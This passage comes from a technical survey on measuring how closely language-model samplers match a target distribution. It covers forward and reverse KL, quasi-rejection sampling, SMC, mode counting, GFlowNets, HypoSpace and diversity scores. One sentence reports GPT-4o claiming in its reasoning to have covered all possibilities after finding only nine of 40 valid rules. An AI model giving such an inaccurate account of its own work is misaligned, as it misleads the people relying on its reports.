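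On the toxicity task, PPO has the lowest reverse KL and contrastive twists have the lowest forward KL, so each does best on the divergence it is trained to reduce. Adding the two divergences cancels any error in log Z and gives totals of 2.18 for contrastive twists, 2.21 for DPG and 2.30 for PPO. These totals are close, and the difference between contrastive twists and DPG is within the noise.

PPO's forward KL is 1.32 nats, 0.25 higher than that of contrastive twists, but this difference doesn't show that PPO dropped a mode. The 1.32 nats average 0.07 per token over 20 tokens, which could come from small errors everywhere. They could also come from PPO producing a mode with 30% of the target's probability in only about one text in 600. But the 1.07 nats of contrastive twists would allow the same mode to appear in only one text in 270. The individual log-weights of the 2,000 target texts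 would be more informative than their average. If PPO had undersampled a mode, a group of similar stories would have much higher weights than the rest.

On the sentiment task, PPO instead had the highest average KL divergence in both directions, including the one it is supposed to minimize. Its results also varied widely between training runs, with confidence intervals of ±0.31 for reverse KL and ±0.20 for forward KL, compared with at most ±0.07 for any other method. This is probably because some PPO runs trained badly. Contrastive twists had the lowest averages in both directions.

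### Infilling and the cost of a large forward KL

On infilling, DPG had the lowest KL divergence in both directions, and its forward KL was 9 nats lower than PPO's. As a rule, importance sampling needs about exp(KL(σ‖q)) draws, so correcting DPG's output would take about 130 draws and correcting PPO's about 1.3 million. On the toxicity task, the correction would take about three draws for contrastive twists and four for PPO.

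The infilling figures are averages over 2,000 continuations, each with its own target, so 130 and 1.3 million are geometric means of the numbers of draws. A particular continuation could need far more or far fewer. If half the targets had a forward KL of zero and half had 9.8 nats, the average would still be 4.9 nats, but the first half would need one draw each and the second half about 18,000 each.

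The gap cannot be attributed entirely to the direction of the KL, because DPG trained on exact target samples, which joint simulation supplies without extra computation on this task, while PPO trained only on its own texts. The twist methods also had exact samples, but two still had a higher forward KL than PPO, by 0.9 nats for RL twists and 5.8 nats for FUDGE twists. Zhao and colleagues recommend DPG when exact samples are available and contrastive twists when they are not.

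Every method has a higher reverse KL than forward KL on infilling, probably because the potential is the probability that the base model continues with the ten given tokens. A bad lead-in can make those tokens astronomically unlikely, and the reverse KL includes the logarithm of that tiny probability, which heavily penalizes such texts. Reverse KL penalizes missing modes only lightly, so FUDGE's 60.93 nats reflects the bad lead-ins it writes more than the good ones it misses.

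These measurements come from a 33-million-parameter model and a model from 2019, with texts of at most 20 tokens. They show that researchers can measure both directions of the KL divergence and that the two can rank methods differently. They are poor evidence about how PPO would compare with DPG on a large modern model that writes whole essays.

### Estimates from the sampler's own draws

Earlier work on distributional policy gradients estimated distances from σ without exact samples or bounds. Khalifa and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the forward KL that decided when their sampling policy should be replaced. With all averages taken over texts from q, the estimates are

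Z ≈ average of w

KL(σ‖q) ≈ average of (w/Z) log(w/Z)

total variation ≈ ½ × average of |w/Z − 1|

If 100 draws from q2 include exactly one text about the blinds, these formulas give 0.778 nats and 0.29, which are the true values. If the draws include none, both estimated distances are zero, so these estimates, like the effective sample size, fail to detect a mode that is missing from the draws.

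Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, built a sampler around such estimates. Ordinary rejection sampling needs a number M that no weight exceeds. Their method, quasi-rejection sampling, works with any positive M. It draws y from q and accepts it with probability min(1, w(y)/M). The accepted texts follow a distribution proportional to

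min(p0(y)φ(y), M q(y))

which matches the target's proportions wherever the weight is at most M and falls short elsewhere. Eikema and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from σ is at most the target's probability of texts with weights above M. Raising M improves accuracy but rejects more draws. For q2, where texts about the blinds have a weight of 60 and all others 1.41, the trade-off is as follows.

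| M | Draws accepted | Share about the blinds | Total variation from σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 100% | 1% | 0.29 |
| 10 | 15% | 6.7% | 0.23 |
| 30 | 5.7% | 17.6% | 0.12 |
| 60 | 3.3% | 30% | 0 |

The theorem's upper limit is 0.30 for every M from 1.41 up to 60 and zero for M of 60 or more, so the direct estimate of total variation is often more useful. That estimate is possible because the probability of an accepted text is known apart from one constant, which can also be estimated from the draws. Eikema and colleagues contrast this with Markov chains, which provide no comparable measure of distance because the probabilities of their samples cannot be computed.

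One target was a set of biographies all about scientists, half of them women. The base model, a GPT-2 trained on biographies, wrote about female scientists 0.14% of the time. A DPG policy raised this to 19.6%, and 69% of its biographies were about scientists. Using the policy as the proposal q and accepting one draw in ten gave 99.7% scientists and 44.8% women. Accepting one in a thousand gave 99.8% and 49.5%.

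At an acceptance rate of one in ten, the estimated total variation distance was still 0.27. The remaining errors in the shares of women and scientists account for only about 0.05 of the 0.27, so most of the distance must come from other features of the biographies, such as which fields or countries they mention. A sampler can therefore nearly meet a distributional condition while its output distribution remains far from σ in features that the condition doesn't constrain.

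A paraphrasing experiment shows a weakness in the estimates. The target was GPT-2's distribution restricted to sentences whose embeddings were very similar to that of a given sentence. The proposal translated the given sentence into German and back, choosing each English token from the 30 most probable. At an acceptance rate of one draw in 100,000, the estimated total variation distances for three sentences were 0.20, 0.42 and nearly zero.

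The near-zero estimate does not show that the sampler covers all the acceptable paraphrases, because the top-30 rule gives many English sentences a probability of exactly zero. The draws never include those sentences, so the estimate of Z omits them and the distance is measured only to the rest of the target. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge in their theory that when the proposal cannot reach part of the target, the upper bound on total variation approaches the missing probability, not zero, as M grows, but the size of that probability cannot be determined from the proposal's draws.

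### A one-sided measure for particle methods

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) measured particle methods on much larger models, Llama 3 and 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The four tasks were writing formal goals for a planning program, designing drug-like molecules, writing SQL database queries, and writing Python for data science. In the first three, a grammar blocks invalid tokens during generation. A slower check, such as running the unfinished program on a test case, adds a second potential.

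Loula and colleagues report log Z − KL(q‖σ), which they call approximation quality. They estimate it by averaging log Ẑ over runs, the same quantity as the lower bound on log Z. Higher values are better, and if one method scores one nat higher than another on the same problem, its reverse KL is one nat lower, apart from the slack in the bound. Values from different problems are not comparable because each problem has its own log Z. Forward KL would have required exact samples, which they considered impractical to obtain for these targets.

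Under a hard constraint, Ẑ is zero and the reverse KL is infinite if every particle in a run breaks the rule. Loula and colleagues therefore evaluate a version of each algorithm that restarts until it produces a valid output. This makes the KL finite but leaves out the computation spent on failed runs, so rejection sampling from the base model would have a KL of zero under a yes-or-no potential even if it needed a million draws per valid text.

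The comparison covers three methods that each use ten particles. The simplest draws texts under the grammar and reweights them by the slow check alone. Importance sampling also corrects the weights for the distortion caused by blocking tokens. SMC adds resampling during generation. Scores are the share of correct answers or, for molecules, a drug-likeness measure from 0 to 1.

| Task | No weight correction | Importance sampling | SMC | Quality gain from correction | Quality gain from resampling |
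|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning goals | 0.289 | 0.257 | 0.419 | yes | yes |
| Molecules | 0.392 | 0.404 | 0.577 | yes | not significant |
| SQL | 0.581 | 0.618 | 0.620 | yes | not significant |
| Data science | – | 0.346 | 0.407 | – | yes |

(The data science task has no grammar, so there is nothing to correct.)

The table only partly supports Loula and colleagues' conclusion that closer approximation of the target drives the gains in performance. Resampling changed quality and scores together on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, molecules, it produced the largest gain in score without a significant change in quality. The weight correction improved quality on all three grammar tasks but clearly improved the score only on SQL. Quality and score therefore agree in four of the seven comparisons.

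The comparison is also rough because the quality figures come from one problem per task, chosen for its typical accuracy, while the scores are averages over whole benchmarks. Measuring quality on 50 problems per task would show whether the methods that improve KL most on a problem also improve accuracy most on it.

As a second kind of evidence, Loula and colleagues grouped outputs with the same meaning, summed the weights in each group, and correlated the totals with the scores. Going from importance sampling to SMC raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.83 for molecules and from 0.68 to 0.79 for planning goals, with smaller increases on the other two tasks. This suggests that the weights help identify which outputs to trust. It is not evidence of coverage, because a run that found only some of the correct answers could still give them more weight than the wrong ones.

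The main limitation of approximation quality as a measure of mode coverage is the direction of its KL divergence. A method that loses half of the target's probability but is otherwise perfect scores only 0.69 nats lower than an exact sampler, whether the lost half was one mode or a hundred.

### Reducing the noise

Sampling noise can easily be as large as the differences between the samplers being compared. The usual estimate of KL(q‖p0), the divergence of q from the base model p0, averages log(q(y)/p0(y)) over texts sampled from q. This estimate is unbiased, but individual log-ratios vary widely and can be negative.

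Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the noise by using probabilities that the models compute anyway. At each position in a sampled text, both models give a probability to every possible next token, not only the one drawn. The estimator replaces the log-ratio of the drawn token with the exact KL between the two next-token distributions:

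KL(q‖p0) ≈ average over texts of Σ_t Σ_v q(v | y_{<t}) log[ q(v | y_{<t}) / p0(v | y_{<t}) ]

This is Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. The resulting estimate is still unbiased, is never negative, and has a variance no higher than the ordinary estimate's.

In the toy case, KL(q2‖p0) is 0.394. The ordinary estimator, given a single draw, returns −0.35 for a window text, 1.45 for a fan text, or −2.30 for a blinds text. The new estimator returns 0.394 every time, because q2 differs from the base model only in its choice of opening word and the estimator sums over all the opening words.

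The new estimator is still somewhat noisy on real texts, because the prefixes are random. Amini and colleagues tested both estimators on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive movie reviews, comparing it with the model before that training. With one text for each of 512 prompts, both estimators averaged 6.76 nats. The standard deviation was 0.16 for the ordinary estimator and 0.11 for the new one. The number of texts needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the new estimator needs about half as many.

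Another popular estimator did much worse. It adds p0(y)/q(y) − 1 to each log-ratio, which keeps every term non-negative and should leave the average unchanged, because p0/q averages 1 over texts from q. In the experiment it averaged 6.28 nats, with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability and the high variance to rare negative reviews to which the earlier model assigned far higher probability. The estimate was 0.48 nats below the average without the added term, so p0/q averaged about 0.52 over the sampled texts. The same shortfall would occur if the draws had missed about half of the earlier model's probability.

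The new estimator measures the distance from the base model, not from σ. The two are related by

KL(q‖σ) = KL(q‖p0) − E_q[log φ(y)] + log Z

so it may seem natural to put the less noisy estimate into the first term. Near the target, this can make the result worse. If q equals σ, then log(q(y)/p0(y)) − log φ(y) + log Z is exactly zero for every text, because random variation in the first two terms cancels. Replacing only the first term destroys the cancellation. In the toy case with an exact sampler, the ordinary estimate of the reverse KL would be 0 on every draw, while the substituted one would be 1.08 for a window text and −0.72 for the fan or blinds. Its average would still be zero, but with a standard deviation of 0.88. A researcher can avoid the problem by computing both versions on the same texts and using the one that varies less.

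For the forward KL, the same method would need the target's next-token probabilities, which are usually unknown. They are known in the prompt-switching task, where the target is the same model under another prompt. On that task, the less noisy estimator could therefore measure a fine-tuned model's KL in both directions.

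## Defining and counting distinct high-reward modes

A KL divergence measures how far a sampler is from the target σ, but it doesn't show which modes the sampler undersamples. Counting modes seems more direct. It works for any sampler that produces texts, including Markov chains, and "12 different proofs" is easier to interpret than "1.3 nats". But the count depends heavily on the rule for deciding whether two texts are different, and a sampler can reach every mode while giving some far too little probability.

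### Rules for what counts as one mode

GFlowNet researchers most often count modes using a rule that combines a reward threshold with a minimum distance. Bengio, Jain and colleagues applied it to molecules in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021). They counted a molecule as a new mode if its reward was above the threshold and its Tanimoto similarity to every mode already counted was below 0.7. Tanimoto similarity is the number of structural features two molecules share, divided by the number that at least one of them has.

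Bengio and colleagues also counted scaffolds, the structures left after removing molecules' side groups. The scaffold acts as a label, and molecules with the same label belong to the same mode. For text, the label could be the final answer of a solution, or the outputs of a program on a set of test inputs. These labels are too coarse if every acceptable text must have the same one. All correct solutions to a multiplication problem end in the same number, and all programs that pass the tests give the same outputs on them, so each problem would have one mode. The labels are more useful when a task has many right answers, such as proposing a hypothesis that fits some data.

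In *Trajectory Balance*, Malkin and colleagues (2022) chose a list of bit strings as the modes and made the reward fall exponentially with the edit distance to the nearest one. They counted a mode as found once the sampler had produced a string within a set distance of it. Choosing the modes in advance gives the count a known maximum, which natural tasks usually lack.

Another rule counts a sequence as a mode only if no sequence within a few letter changes scores higher. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023) tried this rule on RNA sequences in *Local Search GFlowNets*. Their own method kept its lead under this and other variations of the rule, but the ranking of at least one older method changed.

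A trained model can also do the sorting. *Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a classifier to sort images of handwritten digits into ten modes. For text, a language model can compare two answers to see if they express the same idea, but its results may be inconsistent. For example, it may match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Grouping all answers connected by matches would then give one mode, while taking A, B and C in order and comparing each only with the first member of each existing mode would give two.

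### A greedy count

With a distance rule, researchers usually count greedily:

1. Discard every sample whose reward is below the threshold.
2. Go through the rest in some order and keep the first as a representative.
3. Keep a later sample only if it is at least the minimum distance from every representative so far.
4. Report the number of representatives.

Suppose a sampler has found five solutions, in alphabetical order, and the distance between two solutions is the difference between their positions on a line.

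| Solution | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Reward | 8.2 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 7.5 |

With a threshold of 7 and a minimum distance of 5, going through the solutions in the order they were found keeps A, C and E. Starting with the highest reward instead keeps only B and D, because each of the other three is too close to one of them.

| Reward threshold | Minimum distance | Count in order found | Count from best to worst |
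|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The same five solutions can therefore count as one to five modes. On a line, changing the order can at most double the count. The factor can be much larger for molecules or texts, because one solution can have many neighbors that are far from each other. Fixing the order removes this ambiguity. A table of counts at several thresholds and distances shows whether a comparison depends on those choices.

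The threshold alone can change a conclusion considerably. Sinha and colleagues' correction divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome. They added it to REINVENT, a standard method for molecule design, and counted the unique molecules above a reward threshold within 10,000 reward evaluations.

| Threshold | REINVENT | With the correction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5,695 | 7,371 | 1.3 |
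| 0.85 | 418 | 1,580 | 3.8 |

The correction's advantage is 29% at one threshold and almost fourfold at the other. These counts require no minimum distance between molecules, so two that differ by one atom count separately. In the MARA experiment on molecule design, the number of unique high-scoring molecules rose while the number of well-separated ones fell.

### The molecule counts that started the practice

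Bengio and colleagues trained a GFlowNet to build molecules out of fragments, in a space of up to 10^16 states. The reward was a model's prediction of how strongly a molecule would bind to a particular protein. Over training runs of up to a million molecules, the GFlowNet found more than 1,500 scaffolds with a reward above 8, while MARS, a Markov chain method, found fewer than 100. When modes were counted by the Tanimoto rule, with the reward threshold lowered to 7, the GFlowNet found over 500 and MARS again found fewer than 100.

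Lowering the threshold can only add molecules, so the smaller count must come from the Tanimoto rule. The scaffold rule very readily counts molecules as new modes. The best run found 2,339 unique molecules with a reward above 8. If the scaffold count came from a similar run, about two-thirds of these molecules counted as new modes.

The same paper's evidence about proportions is weaker. The GFlowNet's predicted flow into each molecule should be proportional to the training reward, so a plot of their logarithms should have a slope of 1. The fitted slope was 0.58. If the sampler followed those predictions, a molecule that should be ten times as probable as another would be only 3.8 times as probable. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the model underestimates high rewards. Counting modes can't detect this flattening of the distribution, and flattening among the high-reward molecules could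 even raise the count.

Kim and colleagues used the mode count as a main measure. Their method adds a local search to GFlowNet training. The search removes and rebuilds the last part of a finished object, then continues from the new version if its reward is higher. The sampler trains on all the versions. The table compares trajectory balance (TB) with and without local search. "Accuracy" is the sampler's average reward as a percentage of the target's average reward, capped at 100.

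| Task | Modes, TB | Modes, with search | Accuracy, TB | Accuracy, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 (small molecules) | 699 | 793 | 97.8 | 100 |
| sEH (protein-binding molecules) | 706 | 5,228 | 100 | 100 |
| TFBind8 (DNA, 8 letters) | 320 | 316 | 85.6 | 97.1 |
| RNA, first target | 10 | 32 | 33.5 | 87.3 |
| RNA, second target | 6 | 27 | 21.9 | 56.6 |
| RNA, third target | 6 | 18 | 32.7 | 75.8 |

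On sEH, the local search found seven times as many modes, although both methods had perfect accuracy. The cap on accuracy may hide a difference between them, because an average reward that is too high also scores 100, and a search that favors improvements could easily push the average too high. On TFBind8, accuracy rose by 11 points while the mode count barely changed. All eight GFlowNet variants found between 304 and 320 modes there, which suggests that they had found nearly all of them. When samplers find nearly every mode, mode counts cannot be used to distinguish good samplers from mediocre ones.

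### Modes found in training and modes in the final sampler

Bengio and Kim and their colleagues count the modes found over a whole training run, so their counts measure search. This is the right measure for a laboratory that wants a list of drug candidates and will discard the sampler afterwards, but it includes modes found by earlier versions of the sampler that the final version may no longer produce. Suppose a policy writes only about the fan during the first half of training and only about the blinds during the second. It has found both high-reward modes, but every draw from the trained policy is about the blinds.

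Kim and colleagues varied the amount of local search while holding the number of reward evaluations fixed. Going from no search to 15 revisions per molecule raised the mode count from 699 to 800, while the fraction of unique samples fell from 0.98 to 0.96. The fall is small, but it shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions.

Bengio and colleagues used a grid with 16 known modes to compare how quickly different methods visited each mode at least once. With a strong entropy bonus, PPO visited them all faster than uniformly random sampling did. Random sampling also visits every mode eventually, so the count mostly measures speed. Bengio and colleagues therefore also reported the error in the whole distribution, which they could calculate because the grid was small.

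To describe the final sampler, a researcher has to draw texts after training ends and count the modes among them. The number of texts has to be the same for every method, because drawing more can raise the count but never lower it.

### Reaching a mode and giving it its share

The toy sampler q2 produces text about the blinds 1% of the time instead of 30%. Five hundred draws from q2 include at least one such text with probability 1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%. Both high-reward modes, the fan and the blinds, would then count as found, so coverage would be two out of two. But the draws would contain only about 5 texts about the blinds, while an exact sampler would produce about 150.

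Drawing more texts makes this test less informative. Ten draws from q2 would omit the blinds 90% of the time, compared with 3% for an exact sampler, so ten are usually enough to distinguish the two. With 500 draws, both samplers almost always pass.

For targets with two modes, *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) reports whether each mode was found and estimates the fraction of samples belonging to it. A mode counts as found if at least one sample is closer to it than 30% of the distance between the modes.

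To compare these fractions with the target, a researcher needs each mode's share under σ, which can come from exact samples or from base-model draws weighted by φ. In the toy case, 1,000 base-model draws contain about 800 window texts, each with weight 1, and about 100 fan texts and 100 blinds texts, each with weight 6. The weighted totals are 800, 600 and 600, so the correct shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Five hundred draws from q2 would give about 57%, 42% and 1%. The total variation distance between these shares and the correct ones, which Xu uses to measure missing probability, is 0.29.

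The standard error of an observed share f from n draws is √(f(1 − f)/n). For the blinds it is 0.4 percentage points, so random error can't explain an observed share of 1% when the correct share is 30%. The distance between shares is only a lower bound on the distance between the distributions of texts, because a sampler can give a mode the correct share while producing only one of its possible wordings.

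Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, tracked the probabilities of two groups of correct responses during training. The groups had equal reward and were among 300 responses available to a toy policy. A group counted as under-sampled when its expected number of samples per training step, its probability times the number of samples drawn, fell below one. This happened within 1,000 steps in 832 of 900 runs. The group recovered to above one within the next 200 steps in only 2.6% of those runs, and its median probability fell toward zero.

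With equal rewards, σ keeps the two groups in their initial ratio, so if one group vanishes, σ has not been reached. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to random imbalances in small samples, which accumulate from step to step. Whether a group is under-sampled depends on the number of samples per step as well as on its probability. With 8 samples per step, a group with 12% of the probability is under-sampled, while with 32 samples its probability must be below 3.1%.

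### Entropy-based mode coverage

Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond ELBOs*, propose a single number, entropic mode coverage (EMC), for how evenly a sampler spreads over known modes. With M modes and observed shares f_m,

EMC = −Σ_m f_m log_M f_m

Blessing and colleagues describe a mode-coverage score that is 1 when the sampler visits all modes equally often and 0 when it visits only one. The formula printed in their paper instead averages the entropy of each sample's own label. That average is zero whenever each sample clearly belongs to a single mode, however many modes the sampler visits. To get the described behavior, one has to average the labels first and then compute the entropy.

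Of q2's high-reward texts, 97.7% are about the fan and 2.3% are about the blinds, which gives an EMC of 0.16. An exact sampler has an EMC of 1, so EMC detects this imbalance, which the mode count missed because q2 produces both modes.

EMC is misleading when the target's modes have unequal shares. Suppose one of ten correct methods has 91% of the target and the other nine have 1% each. An exact sampler would have an EMC of 0.22, while a sampler that used all ten methods equally often would have the maximum EMC of 1 despite being far from σ. Blessing and colleagues offer a different criterion for such cases. *Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* measures the KL divergence of its digit shares from uniform, which equals (1 − EMC) × log M, so this measure has the same limitation.

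*End-To-End Learning of Gaussian Mixture Priors for Diffusion Sampler* (2025) points out that EMC doesn't measure sample quality either. In the digit-image results of *Beyond ELBOs*, SMC has an EMC of 0.873 but is the second worst of twelve methods by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two collections of samples. A classifier with ten labels must assign every image to some digit, even if the image is noise. A category for unacceptable samples would help. An untrained sampler that spreads widely can also get a high EMC, so Blessing and colleagues report the value from the point in training where the lower bound on log Z was highest.

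### Estimating the modes not yet seen

A batch of draws contains some information about modes the sampler can produce but hasn't yet. Suppose 100 correct solutions use 13 methods. Three methods appear 40, 30 and 16 times, four appear twice each, and six appear once each.

The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next draw uses a new method is

missing mass ≈ f1/n

where f1 is the number of modes seen exactly once. Here it is 6/100 = 6%. To see why this works, remove one of the 100 draws at random. Its method is missing from the other 99 exactly when it appeared only once, which is true of six draws out of 100. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points in this example.

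Chao1 estimates the number of modes instead of their probability:

number of modes ≥ (modes seen) + f1²/(2 f2)

where f2 is the number of modes seen exactly twice. In this example, it gives 13 + 36/8 = 17.5, so there are probably at least four or five unseen methods. The formula is exact, on average, if the rare modes are all equally probable. If some are much rarer than others, the true number is higher, possibly without any practical limit.

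The birthday test estimates how many modes a sampler has from the batch size at which repeats become common. If a sampler has K equally likely modes, a batch of s draws contains a repeat with probability about 1 − exp(−s²/(2K)), which reaches one half when s is about 1.2√K. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) applied the test to image generators. For one kind of generator, batches of about 400 faces contained near-duplicates at least half the time, which suggested that it could produce about 400², or 160,000, different faces.

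The birthday test is mainly sensitive to common modes. If one mode has 10% of the probability, a batch of 17 draws will contain it at least twice more than half the time. Squaring the batch size then gives an estimate of about 289 modes, even if the other 90% of the probability is spread over millions. In the example with 100 solutions, 1,339 of the 4,950 possible pairs (27%) use the same method. Pairs would match at that rate if there were 1/0.27 = 3.7 equally likely methods. A direct count of the same batch gives 13 methods, and Chao1 gives at least 17.5.

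All these estimates describe the sampler that produced the draws, not the target. Because q1 never produces texts about the blinds, a large batch from it contains many texts about the windows and the fan and nothing else. Good–Turing estimates the missing mass as zero, and Chao1 estimates two modes. Both are correct for q1, but q1 still misses 30% of σ. If 100 draws from q2 contain one text about the blinds, Good–Turing estimates that 1% of q2's probability is unseen, but this doesn't measure the 29 percentage points of probability that q2 misplaces relative to the target.

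The same formulas apply to the target when the samples are drawn from it. If the 100 solutions were exact samples from σ, about 6% of σ's probability mass would be on methods missing from that reference set. A sampler that matched the reference set perfectly would still be untested on that 6%.

### Distinct hypotheses from language models

Recent work on scientific hypotheses has started to count distinct ideas separately from outputs. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), a system produced 240 hypotheses that contained only 93 distinct propositions, 68 of them true. A variant called the likely-true ablation produced 41 distinct propositions, 33 of them true. The variant would rank higher on accuracy alone (80% compared with 73%), but it found about half as many true propositions.

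That paper also notes a problem with bootstrapping, a common way to estimate error bars by resampling runs with replacement and repeating the calculation. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the runs on average, along with any claims that appear only in those runs, so bootstrapped counts of distinct claims are too low.

Other benchmarks grade a set of hypotheses without counting them. *Before the Action* (2026) scores a set for breadth and for whether its members pursue different directions. It sets no fixed limit on the number of hypotheses, but extra ones help only if they add meaningful coverage without making the set more repetitive or lowering its quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a hypothesis benchmark that gives less credit to good ideas that appear later in a batch of ten, so the score depends on the order of the answers, much as the greedy count does. Neither approach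 shows how many good hypotheses are missing, because nobody has a complete list.

### HypoSpace: counting against a complete list

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has three tasks for which a program can list every valid hypothesis. A model proposes causal graphs that explain what happened when an experimenter disturbed each node, stacks of blocks that match a view from above, or Boolean rules that predict a child's trait from the parents' traits.

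The benchmark reports three percentages. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations. Uniqueness is the share of proposals that differ from all earlier ones, whether or not they are valid. Recovery is the number of distinct valid proposals divided by the number of valid hypotheses. Models usually get as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses, so perfect recovery requires every proposal to be valid and distinct. The table shows recovery for four of the seven models tested, all released in 2024 or 2025.

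| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs, 6 nodes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 7% |
| Causal graphs, 160 valid hypotheses | 71% | 72% | 58% | – |
| Blocks, 27 valid hypotheses | 99% | 95% | 100% | 14% |
| Blocks, 125 valid hypotheses | 75% | 65% | 79% | – |
| Boolean rules, hardest level | 48% | 47% | 37% | 14% |

On the two larger sets, every proposal from the three stronger models was valid, so their recovery was incomplete only because they repeated proposals. On the hardest Boolean level, GPT-4o had slightly higher validity than GPT-5 (68% vs. 65%) but less than a third of GPT-5's recovery.

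Chen and colleagues attribute low recovery to independent draws from a concentrated distribution. If a few hypotheses hold nearly all the probability, a sampler keeps producing them and rarely reaches the rest. But the draws in their experiment aren't independent, because the model sees its earlier proposals before making the next one. If they were independent, and there were as many draws as valid hypotheses, even a uniform sampler would recover only about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the hypotheses. Five of the six scores on the larger sets are above that, and scores near 100% on 27 hypotheses would be practically impossible with independent draws.

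The benchmark therefore measures how well a model can extend a list without repeating itself, which is little evidence of how much probability the model gives each hypothesis. To measure that, a researcher would have to draw every proposal from the same prompt, without including the earlier proposals.

When the number of proposals tripled on the hardest Boolean level, recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues conclude that more samples don't reliably help. But adding proposals to a list can't remove hypotheses already on it, so the declines must come from random variation between runs or from some other change in the conditions.

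The results show a clear preference for simple hypotheses. At the hardest Boolean level, no model recovered any rule with four or five operators. Chen and colleagues then asked for rules of each length separately, dividing the proposals according to the number of valid rules of that length. Recovery rose for four of the seven models but fell for the other three, and the average fell by 1.6 points. Four models found their first complex rules, but judging by the percentages, three of these found only one out of 29.

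In one test with 40 valid rules, GPT-4o stopped after finding nine and wrote in its reasoning that it had covered all the possibilities. Such a statement from a model is therefore poor evidence of coverage.

The Boolean task also shows how much the definition of a mode matters. The benchmark merges rules that differ only in simple ways, such as "x and y" and "y and x", but otherwise counts different expressions separately even if they always give the same output. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 input–output tables, and the test with 40 valid rules supplied a single observation, which leaves eight. Its 40 modes would become at most eight if they were counted by behavior. Chen and colleagues count expressions because they want to distinguish mechanisms, which is reasonable, but a model that found all eight behaviors could still have a recovery of only 20%.

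### Training on HypoSpace

Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the three HypoSpace tasks and measured recovery in samples from the trained policies. They compared GRPO, FlowRL and IPS-GRPO, which adds their correction to GRPO.

| Method | Causal graphs | Blocks | Boolean rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

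They also plotted the number of distinct valid hypotheses against the number of draws. The curves flattened early for GRPO and FlowRL but kept rising for IPS-GRPO. Such curves are more informative than the final percentages because they show whether a method needs more draws or has nearly stopped producing new valid hypotheses.

These scores are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues because the number of draws differs. Even a uniform sampler needs about 2.3 independent draws per valid hypothesis to recover 90% of the valid hypotheses, but the original benchmark usually allows one draw per valid hypothesis.

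The size of the improvement also depends on the settings. IPS-GRPO estimates each outcome's probability from the samples in a training group, with a floor to prevent extreme corrections. On causal graphs, recovery ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 combinations of group size and floor, and the main result uses the best combination. With a floor of 0.2, recovery was 44% for groups of 16, 26% for 32 and 42% for 64. Sinha and colleagues interpret the variation as a trade-off between bias and noise, but the pattern is too irregular to give much guidance for choosing the settings on a new task.

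σ keeps the valid hypotheses in the base model's proportions, so higher recovery here doesn't mean that IPS-GRPO is closer to σ. If the base model gives simple hypotheses much higher probability than others, an exact sampler of σ would repeat them often and might recover fewer hypotheses than IPS-GRPO.

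## N-gram and embedding diversity scores

Counting modes requires a rule for deciding when two texts are the same solution. Diversity scores don't need such a rule because they measure how much the texts in a batch differ, either in their words or in their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers. The scores need little computation and work for any sampler, but a high score is poor evidence that the sampler matches the target σ.

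### Four scores and one example

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a batch, divided by the total number of n-grams.

Self-BLEU averages BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, over pairs of texts, so a lower score means more diversity. With n-grams of up to two words, BLEU is the geometric mean of two shares, the share of one text's words that also occur in the other and the same share for its word pairs. The score is lowered if the first text is shorter than the second.

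Mean embedding distance is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity between two texts' embeddings, over all pairs.

The Vendi score starts from an n-by-n table K of the similarities among n texts, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues λ_i of K/n add up to 1, and the score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The score equals 1 if all the texts are identical and the number of texts if no two have any similarity, so it measures the effective number of different texts. The similarities can be computed from n-grams or embeddings.

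In the toy case of cooling a room, one batch contains four texts: "open the window" twice, "turn on the fan", and "draw the blinds". A second batch replaces one copy of "open the window" with "open a window". Suppose the embedding model assigns a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the two window phrasings and 0.4 to any two texts about different solutions.

| Score | Window text repeated | Window text paraphrased |
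|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Self-BLEU (up to two words) | 0.17 | 0 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.500 | 0.508 |
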